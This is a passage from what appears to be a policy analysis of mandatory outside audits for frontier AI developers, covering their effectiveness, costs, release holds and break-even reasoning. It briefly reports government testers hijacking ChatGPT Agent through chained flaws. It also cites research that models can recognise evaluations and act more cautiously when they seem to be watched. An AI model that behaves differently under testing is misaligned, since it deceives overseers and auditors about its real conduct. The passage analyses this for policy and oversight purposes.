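*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those in countries whose governments refused to admit its inspectors. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in a client's controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the board began to inspect the companies' auditors, which suggests that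 investors trusted the numbers more.

These studies are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways. But their results point in the same direction as those from Gujarat, and they come from a rich country where companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Inspection hasn't made audits reliable, though. In 2024 the PCAOB's inspectors concluded that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39 percent of the audits reviewed. The board deliberately picks many of the riskiest audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, the first auditors of AI developers will lack the settled standards and century of practice that company auditors have.

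Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw auditors' accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good AI audits are. Without something like this, a legislature may never learn whether its audit mandate works.

### What outside testing of AI has achieved

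For AI, the only evidence is from individual cases. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two previously unknown security flaws that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined the flaws with another attack and could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British government testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on weak points in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to repairs. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with the US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them because of one attack that government testers found.

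Brundage and colleagues report that in some cases developers made such repairs before release. Outsiders find faults partly because they work differently from the developer's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that outside assessors can use a different method to check whether a safety conclusion still holds, or supply expertise that a developer lacks.

These cases show that outside testers can find serious faults and that developers fix at least some of them. The cases are much weaker evidence for a mandate, which is aimed mainly at developers that would not volunteer for testing. The developers in these cases did volunteer, chose which successes to publicise, and could often fix faults without delaying a product for long.

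Voluntary testing can also leave outsiders dependent on staff who take a risk by talking to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and later signed agreements with four evaluation groups. Either way, a legal right to interview staff, as in the FRONTIER Act, would give employees a safer way to speak to an auditor.

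#### What a clean test result can show

Suppose an auditor asks a model for help with a cyberattack 3,000 times and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)^n

If a model refuses all n harmful requests in a set of independent tests, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 tests, that is about one failure in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, if criminals made a million such requests, the model could still help them about 1,000 times.

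Even this assumes the test requests resemble the real ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from these results beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex, because a group of cooperating agents has many more sources of variation than a single model.

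Testers may also fail to imagine how people will use a model. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, give the example of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that had a language model plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Evaluators had assumed that a model that only wrote text could not do this, and no internal audit had tested for it. Manheim and colleagues therefore want auditors to check how a company monitors its models after release, since monitoring real use closely can catch what a test missed.

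#### Models that recognise a test

The plants in Gujarat knew when auditors would visit, so they could run their filters properly for a day. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test. On the road, some of those cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

A language model might do something similar without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

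A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better during it. In the Transluce experiment, models became somewhat more cautious with a user who seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they could still be large on the few requests that matter most. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and auditors could similarly study logs of a model's real work. They would need much more access than they need for a test through the public interface, and users' privacy would need strong protection.

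### Are there enough auditors?

According to CNBC, the largest developers now rely on a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem is that evaluators need a viable way to fund their work.

A basic audit mandate might not need many people. If it covered ten developers and each annual audit took eight people three months, it would need the equivalent of 20 people working full time. A law that kept eight people at each developer all year, as the continuing assessment in the FRONTIER Act might, would need 80. Even 80 is manageable, but these people must understand frontier models well, and many of them could probably earn more at the companies they audit.

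Auditors also have to be independent. In a Korea Times commentary, the founders of an AI assurance company point out that many specialist laboratories have research relationships with the developers they would examine. The field is so small that a rule against all such ties could disqualify most of the people who know enough to do the audits.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) replies that the FRONTIER Act would itself attract engineers and auditors to the field. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports this. When researchers there offered a fee that covered the cost of a proper audit, more auditors applied in both years than the researchers needed. But those auditors already had certificates and knew how to take the readings. Money can quickly draw people into AI auditing, but developing a good method will take longer.

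### False assurance

A weak audit could be worse than none, because people who trust it may take fewer precautions. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

The 2008 financial crisis strongly supports this warning. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recalls that banks paid credit rating agencies to grade bundles of loans. If an agency's analyst refused to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. An agency that refused lost business immediately, while agencies that gave lenient grades were penalized only about a decade later, and never enough to threaten their survival. The government had certified these agencies, just as it would license IVOs. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the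 same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

AI auditors could face even less discipline. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient auditor might prosper for years before a catastrophe exposed its poor work. In the meantime, because a developer had passed its audit, a hospital might connect the developer's AI agent to more of its systems, or a legislature might drop a stricter bill.

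Suppose an audit reduces the expected harm from each use of a model by a fraction r, but the trust it creates increases use in risky settings by a fraction g. Total harm falls only if

(1 − r)·(1 + g) < 1, which means g < r/(1 − r)

An audit that cuts the harm per use by 10 percent increases total harm if risky use grows by more than about 11 percent. An audit that halves the harm per use reduces total harm unless risky use more than doubles. False assurance is therefore mainly a danger with shallow audits, which are the only kind available at first.

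Nobody has measured g for AI. Customers have bought frontier models in huge quantities without any required audit, so few seem to be waiting for one. An audit may reassure legislators and judges more easily. Scholl mainly criticizes a voluntary scheme that gives certified developers some protection from lawsuits, which a mandate need not do.

History also partly supports the case for independent verification. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* replies that financial auditing became credible only over decades, as governments responded to crises with shared standards, licensing and oversight. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, so it has a stake in this argument. Its history is accurate but less reassuring than it suggests, because investors lost fortunes at Enron before Congress created a body to inspect auditors, and a comparable failure in AI could kill people.

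Auditors can reduce false assurance by making clear how little they checked. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, for instance because the developer has changed the model. Manheim and colleagues argue that audit standards also go out of date, and that a fixed standard suited to ChatGPT as first released would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. They propose a permanent board to keep standards current.

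The evidence from Gujarat counters the most pessimistic version of the objection. Auditors who had been inventing numbers began to report mostly accurate ones within two years. But this was after the researchers had stopped plants from choosing and paying them, the arrangement Scholl distrusts.

### Who picks, pays and checks the auditor

| Audit | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who checks the auditor | What follows a bad finding | Result |
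|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The regulator, rarely | Penalties in principle, but the regulator distrusted the reports | About 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random choice; a central fund pays | Engineers repeat a fifth of the readings | The same penalties, with more reliable reports | False reports down about 80%; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |
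| New York City hiring tools | The employer or its software supplier | Nobody regularly | No duty to change the tool | Under 5% of employers studied had posted an audit |
| EU platforms | The platform | Nobody regularly | Adopt the recommendations or explain | Faults found; effect on safety unmeasured |
| US company accounts | The company | PCAOB inspectors | Corrections, penalties and distrust from investors | Better audits where inspectors have access |
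| Illinois AI audits | The developer | Nobody regularly | Fines for breaking its own framework or the act | Starts in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The developer, from a licensed list | An official who can revoke licences | A written reply; suspension if danger is imminent | Not law |

Company auditing suggests that required audits can do some good even when the company picks and pays the auditor, if someone competent checks the auditor's work. Auditors have little to gain from honesty when nobody checks, as in Gujarat under the old rules.

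Several proposals would break the financial tie between developer and auditor. California's officials might assign auditors to developers. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would fund evaluators itself, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would have insurers assess the risk instead. In a small field, an auditor assigned at random may not understand the developer's systems. An official could instead choose among qualified auditors and collect the fee from the developer.

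California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The registry law that California passed in September regulates auditors' conduct but still allows those contracts.

Miranda Bogen of CDT argues that outside testers need other tools to change what companies do. The tools she listed for Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, include standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibility. The duty to fix deficiencies matters most for unpriced harm. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but a developer in Illinois may face no penalty if its auditor finds a dangerous weakness that its framework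 doesn't mention.

Illinois still has time to improve its audits before they begin in 2028. If the law covers ten developers, re-checking a fifth of the audits would mean two a year, which a small team of experts could manage. The state would first have to give that team the right to see the unredacted reports and the evidence behind them.

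## What audits cost and who bears it

Re-checking two audits a year would add little to the cost of the Illinois mandate, but the audits themselves will cost more. Developers will pay fees, spend staff time, risk an outsider leaking a secret and, under some proposals, release products later. These costs are best considered separately, because the largest can be a hundred times the smallest and different people bear them.

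### Fees and staff time

Prices for frontier AI audits are hard to find because developers' contracts with outside assessors are mostly private and nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law. Any figure for the cost of an audit is therefore a guess.

Staffing gives a rough estimate of what an audit would cost. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 a year for each full-time person, to cover salary, equipment, insurance and profit. The basic audit in the earlier staffing example, with eight people for three months, would cost $1 million. Keeping the same team at the developer all year would cost $4 million, and the highest assurance levels would cost even more.

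The developer's own staff also have to find documents, answer questions and help repeat tests. In financial auditing, this kind of work can cost as much as the auditor. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) draws on a 2013 survey of companies that had to have their financial controls audited. Auditors' fees made up almost half of those companies' compliance costs.

The staff time that audits take may matter more in frontier AI than its monetary cost suggests. The people who can best explain a model's safeguards to an auditor are often those who would otherwise be improving them. If ten of them spend a tenth of the year on the audit, the company loses a person-year of safety work. An audit that uncovers a serious weakness is easily worth that time, but one that only confirms procedural details, such as that a committee met, is not.

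Estimates of the cost of regulating AI can diverge widely, as they did for the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, claimed that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures objected that the think tank had assumed a typical company had no suitable controls in place.

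None of these numbers covers audits of frontier developers, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. But the same disagreement will arise over those audits. A developer that already tests its models, keeps good records and invites evaluators in will spend much less to comply with a mandate than one that starts from nothing.

### The risk of leaks

A leak could cost a developer more than the audit fee. Suppose its training methods are worth $1 billion to it, and an audit adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance that they leak in a given year. The expected loss for that year is $1 million. If the audit adds 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million, well above the fees guessed at here. So a developer has good reason to care how the auditor works.

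Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on site. If state officials obtain auditors' notes or work papers, those documents are exempt from public-records requests. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider should read. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

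These precedents are encouraging, but frontier AI has few qualified auditors, so the same people might examine both OpenAI and Anthropic. Even an honest auditor can't forget what worked at one company when examining the next. Stricter secrecy rules, such as a ban on taking notes, make auditors work more slowly and may cause them to miss more.

In the worst leak, a thief would use an auditor's access to copy a model's weights. Outsiders would suffer some of the damage, so the audit would have created the kind of unpriced harm it was supposed to prevent. This risk mainly concerns deeper technical audits, because an auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights to check whether a company followed its own release procedure.

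### What governments spend

California's fiscal notes cover the state's costs but not what developers would pay for audits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimates that a registry of AI auditors would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year for software, staff, complaints and enforcement. The estimate was for the July 2025 version of the bill. Under the version Newsom signed, auditors pay annual registration fees, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). If fees had to cover the whole estimate and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a small nonprofit might leave the field or pass the cost on to its clients.

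Legislators knew even less about the cost of SB 813. A January 2026 analysis on GovBuddy of an earlier version of the bill called the workload for California's Department of Justice "unknown, potentially significant".

A full regulator would cost more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a state AI safety commission proposed in a ballot initiative would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The commission could conduct audits and sometimes delay more capable systems. The companies it regulates would generally pay for it through penalties, registration fees and yearly assessments of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue.

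Illinois also requires each large frontier developer to pay a pro rata share of what the state spends on administering the act, so taxpayers should bear little of that cost. If the state spent $3 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would pay $300,000. The act does not specify whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue, which matters most to the smallest company covered.

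### CCIA's $600 billion

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) gives a much larger figure, claiming that the federal government would save about $600 billion through 2035 if Congress preempted state AI laws. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

About $39 billion of the savings would come from cheaper government contracts. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive, and that uniform rules would raise its use among professional-services contractors by 20 percent. It multiplies the two to get a 3 percent gain, then applies that to $1.3 trillion of federal spending over ten years.

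The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a projection from Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. CCIA then calculates the additional GDP in each year and counts 17.3 percent of it as federal tax. But the projection covers AI's whole effect on the economy, and CCIA attributes all of it to preemption. That would be correct only if state laws would otherwise eliminate every economic gain from AI. If state laws would reduce the gains by a tenth, preemption would bring in about $56 billion. If they would reduce them by a hundredth, it would bring in less than $6 billion.

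Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated savings of up to $269 billion in another version of the calculation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the $600 billion figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity and is not an independent estimate.

CCIA's calculation does not include audit costs. CCIA published it in November 2025, before any state had required audits of frontier developers. If 20 developers each spent $10 million a year on audits and staff time, they would spend a total of $2 billion over ten years, about a third of 1 percent of CCIA's figure.

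At the opposite extreme, some supporters of state laws dismiss the costs of regulation. The New York State Senate's opinion piece *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* calls them trivial for trillion-dollar companies and says critics "don't even bother to estimate" them. The fees would probably be trivial for the largest developers, but the cost of a long release hold would not be.

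### Lessons from Sarbanes-Oxley

The best evidence on how audit costs fall on large and small companies comes from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The section requires managers of listed American companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to examine and report on those controls. The Illinois audit likewise covers a company's internal controls. Section 404(b) exempts smaller companies, so economists can compare companies on either side of the size threshold.

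The early costs were far higher than officials had led companies to expect. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that the managers' assessment would cost an average of $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fee. In a survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, 217 companies reported an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. That figure isn't directly comparable with the SEC's, because it included auditors' fees and came mostly from large companies. Costs later fell, particularly after 2007, when regulators removed procedures they considered unnecessary, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' summary of an SEC staff study. Legislators who require AI audits should likewise expect the first few years to be the most expensive.

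Small companies paid more for audits relative to their revenue. Fox News reported an early GAO finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, against 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion. More recently, GAO examined 96 companies and found that fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption. GAO cautions that this sample can't represent all companies. The gap between small and large companies partly reflects the quality of their control systems as well as their size, because large companies tend to have better systems, which leave the auditor with less to do.

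Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands were exempt from the rule, and economists found that some kept themselves below that line by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders. The RAND Corporation found that higher costs had prompted more small companies to leave the stock market. Among companies with $75 million to $250 million of publicly held shares, SEC staff found no conclusive evidence that Section 404(b) affected decisions about where to list.

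Whether the benefits were worth the cost depends on which companies and which benefits one counts. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, isolated the law's effects by using the fact that smaller companies could delay compliance. Section 404 led companies to report their earnings more conservatively, but it imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small firms, which suggests that investors thought the owners of these firms lost more than they gained.

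This result is a poor guide to whether AI audits are worthwhile. A developer's share price would reflect the cost of an audit but not most of the benefit to people outside the company, such as patients whose hospital avoids a cyberattack. An AI audit mandate could therefore reduce the value of every company it covers and still benefit society.

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that the exemption saved small firms $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. According to Freewritings.law (2018), the study covered 5,302 exempt firms, so the average saving was only about $73,000 per firm. But some exempt firms failed to disclose and fix weak controls, which lowered their operating performance by a total of $719 million. The study also found that share prices were slow to reflect the undisclosed problems, which delayed a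 $935 million fall in market value.

The exemption seems to have cost more than it saved, but the difference is less clear than these totals suggest. The $935 million is a delayed loss that mostly hurt people who bought the shares too early, so it shouldn't simply be added to the $719 million. The $388 million also leaves out the staff time that exempt firms saved. If that time had cost as much as the fees, the firms would have saved $776 million, slightly more than they lost. The actual savings were probably smaller, because exempt firms still had to assess their own controls.

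SEC staff considered a wider exemption in 2011 and found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011). In May 2026, however, the SEC proposed a change that would cut the share of companies needing the auditor's report from 35 to 19 percent, as the accounting firm Schneider Downs explains. Some critics of the proposal argue that audit fees are easier to count than frauds and errors that never happened. This problem will be worse for AI regulators, who will know what every audit cost but have no record of the disasters it prevented.

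### What a week's delay costs

The table compares the cost of waiting to release a model with a $5 million yearly audit fee, which is a little above the $4 million guess for a team that stays all year. The table assumes the new model would add 10 percent to the developer's revenue.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Fee as a share of revenue | Revenue deferred by each week of delay | Delay that defers as much revenue as the fee |
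|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1% | About $1 million | 5 weeks |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | About $10 million | 4 days |
| $65 billion | Under 0.01% | $125 million | 7 hours |

The audit fee matters more than a few weeks' delay to a developer just above the Illinois threshold, but it hardly matters to one with $65 billion in revenue, about Anthropic's annual rate last July. A 30-day release hold, like the one in Gottheimer's bill, could defer about $536 million of the larger developer's revenue, more than 100 times the fee. The Illinois audit doesn't delay releases, so the two measures burden the same company very differently, even though critics might call both red tape.

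The developer can reduce the delay by submitting a model while it finishes other preparations. If 20 of the 30 days overlapped with work it had to do anyway, the hold would defer only about $179 million.

The cost of a delay also depends on whether revenue is postponed or lost. Suppose the new model earns $125 million a week for a year, until a successor replaces it. If a one-week hold also delays the successor by a week, the developer gets its full year of revenue and loses only the interest, about $12.5 million at 10 percent a year. If the successor arrives on the original date, the developer loses a week's revenue, $125 million, less what it saves on computing.

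The cost to society could be smaller or larger than the cost to the developer. Suppose customers pay $125 million for a week's use of the model but would have paid up to $250 million. If they can all switch for the week to a rival's model that is 90 percent as useful, society loses about $25 million, leaving aside computing costs, and most of the developer's lost revenue goes to the rival. If customers have no substitute, society loses $250 million. Customers bear half of that loss, though they have no say in how quickly the reviewers work.

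A hold on new models that covers every developer shifts some of the burden from developers to their customers. Each developer loses fewer customers to rivals, because the rivals' new models have to wait too, but customers have fewer good substitutes. This may be one reason leading developers could accept a common hold more easily than their users could.

### Who falls above the threshold

A fixed audit fee affects prices much less than a delay does. The fee doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer, so the developer has little reason to charge more, and its owners bear most of the fee. Customers would pay higher prices mainly if the cost of audits discouraged new competitors.

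Audits seem unlikely to be unaffordable for the developers covered by current thresholds, though the burden is uneven. If staff time doubles the cost of a $5 million audit to $10 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 2 percent of its revenue on the audit, while one with $65 billion spends less than 0.02 percent. Two percent could hurt a newcomer in a price war. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model, which may cost $100 million or more, can probably afford an audit.

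Costs also jump at the threshold. If a developer keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, it needs an extra $50 million in sales to earn back a $5 million fee, so it would make more profit with $499 million in revenue than with $540 million. The history of Section 404 suggests that some companies would stay small for this reason. Frontier developers have less reason to, because a company that doubles its revenue every year gets from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks. The Illinois threshold includes affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't get under it by splitting itself in two.

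Counting affiliates' sales has a stranger effect on newcomers. A small AI laboratory owned by a large retailer counts as large once it trains a frontier model, but an independent laboratory with billions from investors and no sales does not. Accounting rules deliberately exempt low-revenue companies. In 2020 the SEC added a revenue test to spare companies, such as biotechnology firms, that spend years developing a product before they sell anything. This exemption makes sense for accounts because a company with no sales has no sales figures to inflate, but an AI laboratory with no sales could still have a dangerous model and could even give it away.

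Revenue is a good measure of whether a developer can afford an audit, but a poor measure of whether it needs one. Schneider Downs makes a similar criticism of size tests in accounting and suggests also considering past control failures and the complexity of a company's technology. An AI law could similarly require a smaller developer to be audited after a serious incident or once its models show a dangerous ability.

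More companies will have to pay for audits as more models cross the compute threshold. In Illinois, the total cost need not grow as fast as the number of models, because the act requires one audit per developer per year, regardless of how many models the developer has. If 25 large developers had built all 200 models in the 2030 projection that Mondaq cites, auditing each company at $5 million would cost $125 million a year in total. A law that required a review of every model before release would add another cost and another delay with each new model.

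## How to weigh the two risks

A legislature can estimate roughly what audits will cost, but it can't know in advance whether developers would have been careful enough without them. It may therefore waste money by requiring audits of developers that already had good reason to take care, or it may leave developers alone when their incentives were too weak and expose the public to danger that an audit would have reduced.

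### A break-even rule

Let q be the chance that incentives fail, meaning that developers take too little care without a mandate. Let G be the yearly gain to society if a mandate then closed the whole gap between the care they take and the best level. A real mandate captures only a share e of that gain, and it costs C a year, including staff time and any delay. If incentives were sufficient, the mandate gains nothing and still costs C. On average, it pays if

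q·e·G > C, which means q > C/(e·G)

In the earlier illustration, which used invented numbers, a developer that expected to pay a tenth of a $100 billion loss spent too little on care. Society would have gained $335 million a year if the developer had spent the best amount, so that is the value of G. Suppose a yearly audit costs $10 million in fees and staff time, and e is 1. The audit is then worth its cost if q is above about 3 percent. Someone who thinks developers' incentives are probably fine, but concedes a 5 percent chance that they aren't, should support it.

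If the law also delays one major release a year by two weeks, the total cost rises to $260 million, using the earlier figure of $125 million a week for a developer with $65 billion in revenue. Then q must exceed about 78 percent, so the same person should oppose this version.

The $260 million includes the developer's delayed revenue as if all of it were lost to society. If customers could switch to a rival's model that was 90 percent as useful, as in the earlier example, the cost to society would be closer to $60 million and the threshold would be about 18 percent. If they had no substitute, the cost would be about $510 million, more than the mandate's largest possible benefit in this illustration.

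Halving e doubles each threshold. If the mandate captures only half the possible gain, the periodic audit is worthwhile once q exceeds about 6 percent. For the version with a release hold, q would have to exceed about 155 percent, so that version would not be worthwhile even if it were certain that incentives had failed.

The value of e depends heavily on how legislators write the law and, as in Gujarat, on who picks, pays and checks the auditor. In the earlier examples, e was about 0.9 when the audit held a developer to an ambitious promise, zero when it confirmed spending the developer would have done anyway, and about minus 1.4 when a shallow audit halved what the developer expected to pay for harm.

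Even a well-written law can't bring e, the share of the possible gain that an audit captures, close to 1 while the tests are poor. But a cheap audit can pay for itself even when e is low. If q is 50 percent, a $10 million audit is worth the money as long as e is above 6 percent.

Incentives can also fail partially. If a developer expects to pay a quarter of the loss, the gap is $81 million a year, and the $10 million audit is justified only if q is above 12 percent. If a legislature thinks the share is equally likely to be 50, 25, 10 or 5 percent, the average gap is about $308 million, and more than 90 percent of that comes from the two lowest shares. A fairly small chance that incentives are very weak can therefore justify a cheap audit, even if they are probably adequate.

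### How large the losses must be

The illustration assumes a $100 billion disaster. If the loss is $1 billion and the other numbers stay the same, extra care is not worth its cost in the model. The expected loss is then $10 million a year, and the first $1 million spent on care reduces it by 2 percent, or $200,000. Developers already spend as much on care as is best for society, so the mandate only adds a cost. Yet Illinois classifies a risk as catastrophic starting at $1 billion in property damage.

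The table shows how the thresholds change with the size of the loss when e is 1. In the last row, the developer could pay at most $100 billion and expects to pay a tenth of that, so it bears only 1 percent of the loss.

| Possible loss | Share the developer expects to pay | Yearly gain from closing the gap | Audit at $10 million pays if q exceeds | Audit and two-week hold at $260 million pay if q exceeds |
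|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | None | Never pays | Never pays |
| $10 billion | 10% | $15.3 million | 65% | Never pays |
| $20 billion | 10% | $81 million | 12% | Never pays |
| $100 billion | 10% | $335 million | 3% | 78% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $4.7 billion | 0.2% | 6% |

People who disagree about release holds may therefore agree about developers' incentives but disagree about whether a trillion-dollar accident is possible. Someone who thinks the worst possible AI accident would cost $20 billion has little reason to support a hold, however cynical they are about the companies.

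The expected cost of an accident is its probability multiplied by the loss, so frequent small accidents can matter as much as rare large ones. A 10 percent yearly chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion. The break-ins of 2026 were fairly frequent, but the known damage from each seems to have been far below $1 billion. On their own, they are a weak reason for an expensive mandate, and they matter more as evidence that developers can lose control of their systems.

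### Break-even analysis without good probabilities

Regulators already use break-even analysis when they can't quantify a rule's benefits. An analyst calculates how large the unknown benefit would have to be to cover the rule's cost, then considers whether a benefit of that size is plausible. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, points out that agencies often have to decide without being able to quantify an action's benefits or costs. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents break-even analysis as an aid to that decision, though the final judgment belongs to the president and his appointees.

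If preventing a death is worth $13 million, a road safety rule that costs $130 million a year has to prevent ten deaths a year to justify its cost. That seems achievable if the hazard kills 500 people a year and very unlikely if it kills 12.

A similar calculation for AI needs no estimate of q. A $10 million audit breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. With the two-week hold, it would have to lower the chance by 26 in 10,000. Road safety officials can count deaths, but nobody has a comparable count of AI disasters, so an expert could defend an estimate above or below 1 in 10,000.

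Break-even analysis is therefore most useful when the threshold falls outside the range of reasonable opinion. After the summer's incidents, a q below 3 percent would be hard to defend, so the analysis nearly settles the question for a cheap audit with a high e. When the threshold is 78 percent, reasonable people could put q on either side of it, and they can use the analysis only to identify what they disagree about.

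A break-even test can also justify almost any rule, even a useless one. If a pandemic would cost $13 trillion, as in the earlier estimate, a $10 million audit would break even by lowering the yearly chance of one by less than one in a million. Opponents can likewise argue that a release hold might delay a medicine that would save a million lives, even if the chance is tiny. Both sides should have to explain how the effect they claim would come about. For an audit, that means naming a weakness the auditor could find and someone with the power and motive to fix it.

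A legislature unwilling to guess q could instead compare how much each mistake would cost. For the $10 million audit, an unnecessary mandate wastes $10 million a year, while failing to impose a necessary one forgoes $325 million. For the version with a hold, the figures are $260 million and $75 million. A legislature that wanted to limit its largest possible loss would therefore require the audit but not the hold. This method always gives the same answer as assuming that q is 50 percent, so it still relies on a probability that the legislature might not believe.

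### Acting early or waiting

Besides adopting or rejecting a mandate now, a legislature can wait and decide later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed a similar choice about developing natural land. Suppose flooding a valley for a dam is worth $10 million, while preserving it is equally likely to be worth $4 million or $14 million, an average of $9 million. A planner who compares averages will build the dam. But a planner who can wait and learn the true value will preserve the valley half the time and build the dam the other half, for an average of $12 million. Waiting is worth up to $2 million more than building immediately because a flooded valley can't be restored. Economists call this gain quasi-option value.

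Both sides of the argument over audits can appeal to irreversibility. A disaster that kills people can't be undone, and neither can the publication of a dangerous model's weights, which favours preventing them before the evidence is complete. But a law can also be hard to reverse, which favours waiting. Companies can't recover what they spend to comply, and auditors who earn a living from a mandate will lobby to keep it.

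Suppose a mandate captures a tenth of the $335 million gain when incentives fail, and the chance that they fail is 40 percent. At a cost of $10 million a year, the mandate gains $23.5 million a year if incentives fail and loses $10 million if they don't, for an average gain of $3.4 million. Suppose also that evidence will settle the question in two years. Leaving aside interest, the average gains over 20 years are:

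- $68 million from a mandate that starts now and can't be repealed;
- $169 million from waiting two years and then requiring audits only if incentives have failed;
- $176 million from a mandate that starts now and ends after two years if it proves unnecessary.

Waiting does much better than a permanent mandate, because it avoids 18 years of possibly useless audits. A mandate that legislators really can repeal does slightly better than waiting.

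The case for waiting assumes that the evidence will arrive whether or not anyone is auditing. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. Some evidence about developers will appear without a mandate, such as court settlements and insurance prices. But outsiders may never learn whether companies follow their own release rules unless somebody with access checks. A legislature that waits for that kind of evidence could know little more in two years than it does now, which would defeat the purpose of waiting.

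### Economic models of timing

Several economists have worked out how fast society should adopt a technology that might prove dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors won't be able to switch back if it does. Society becomes more confident that the new technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster.

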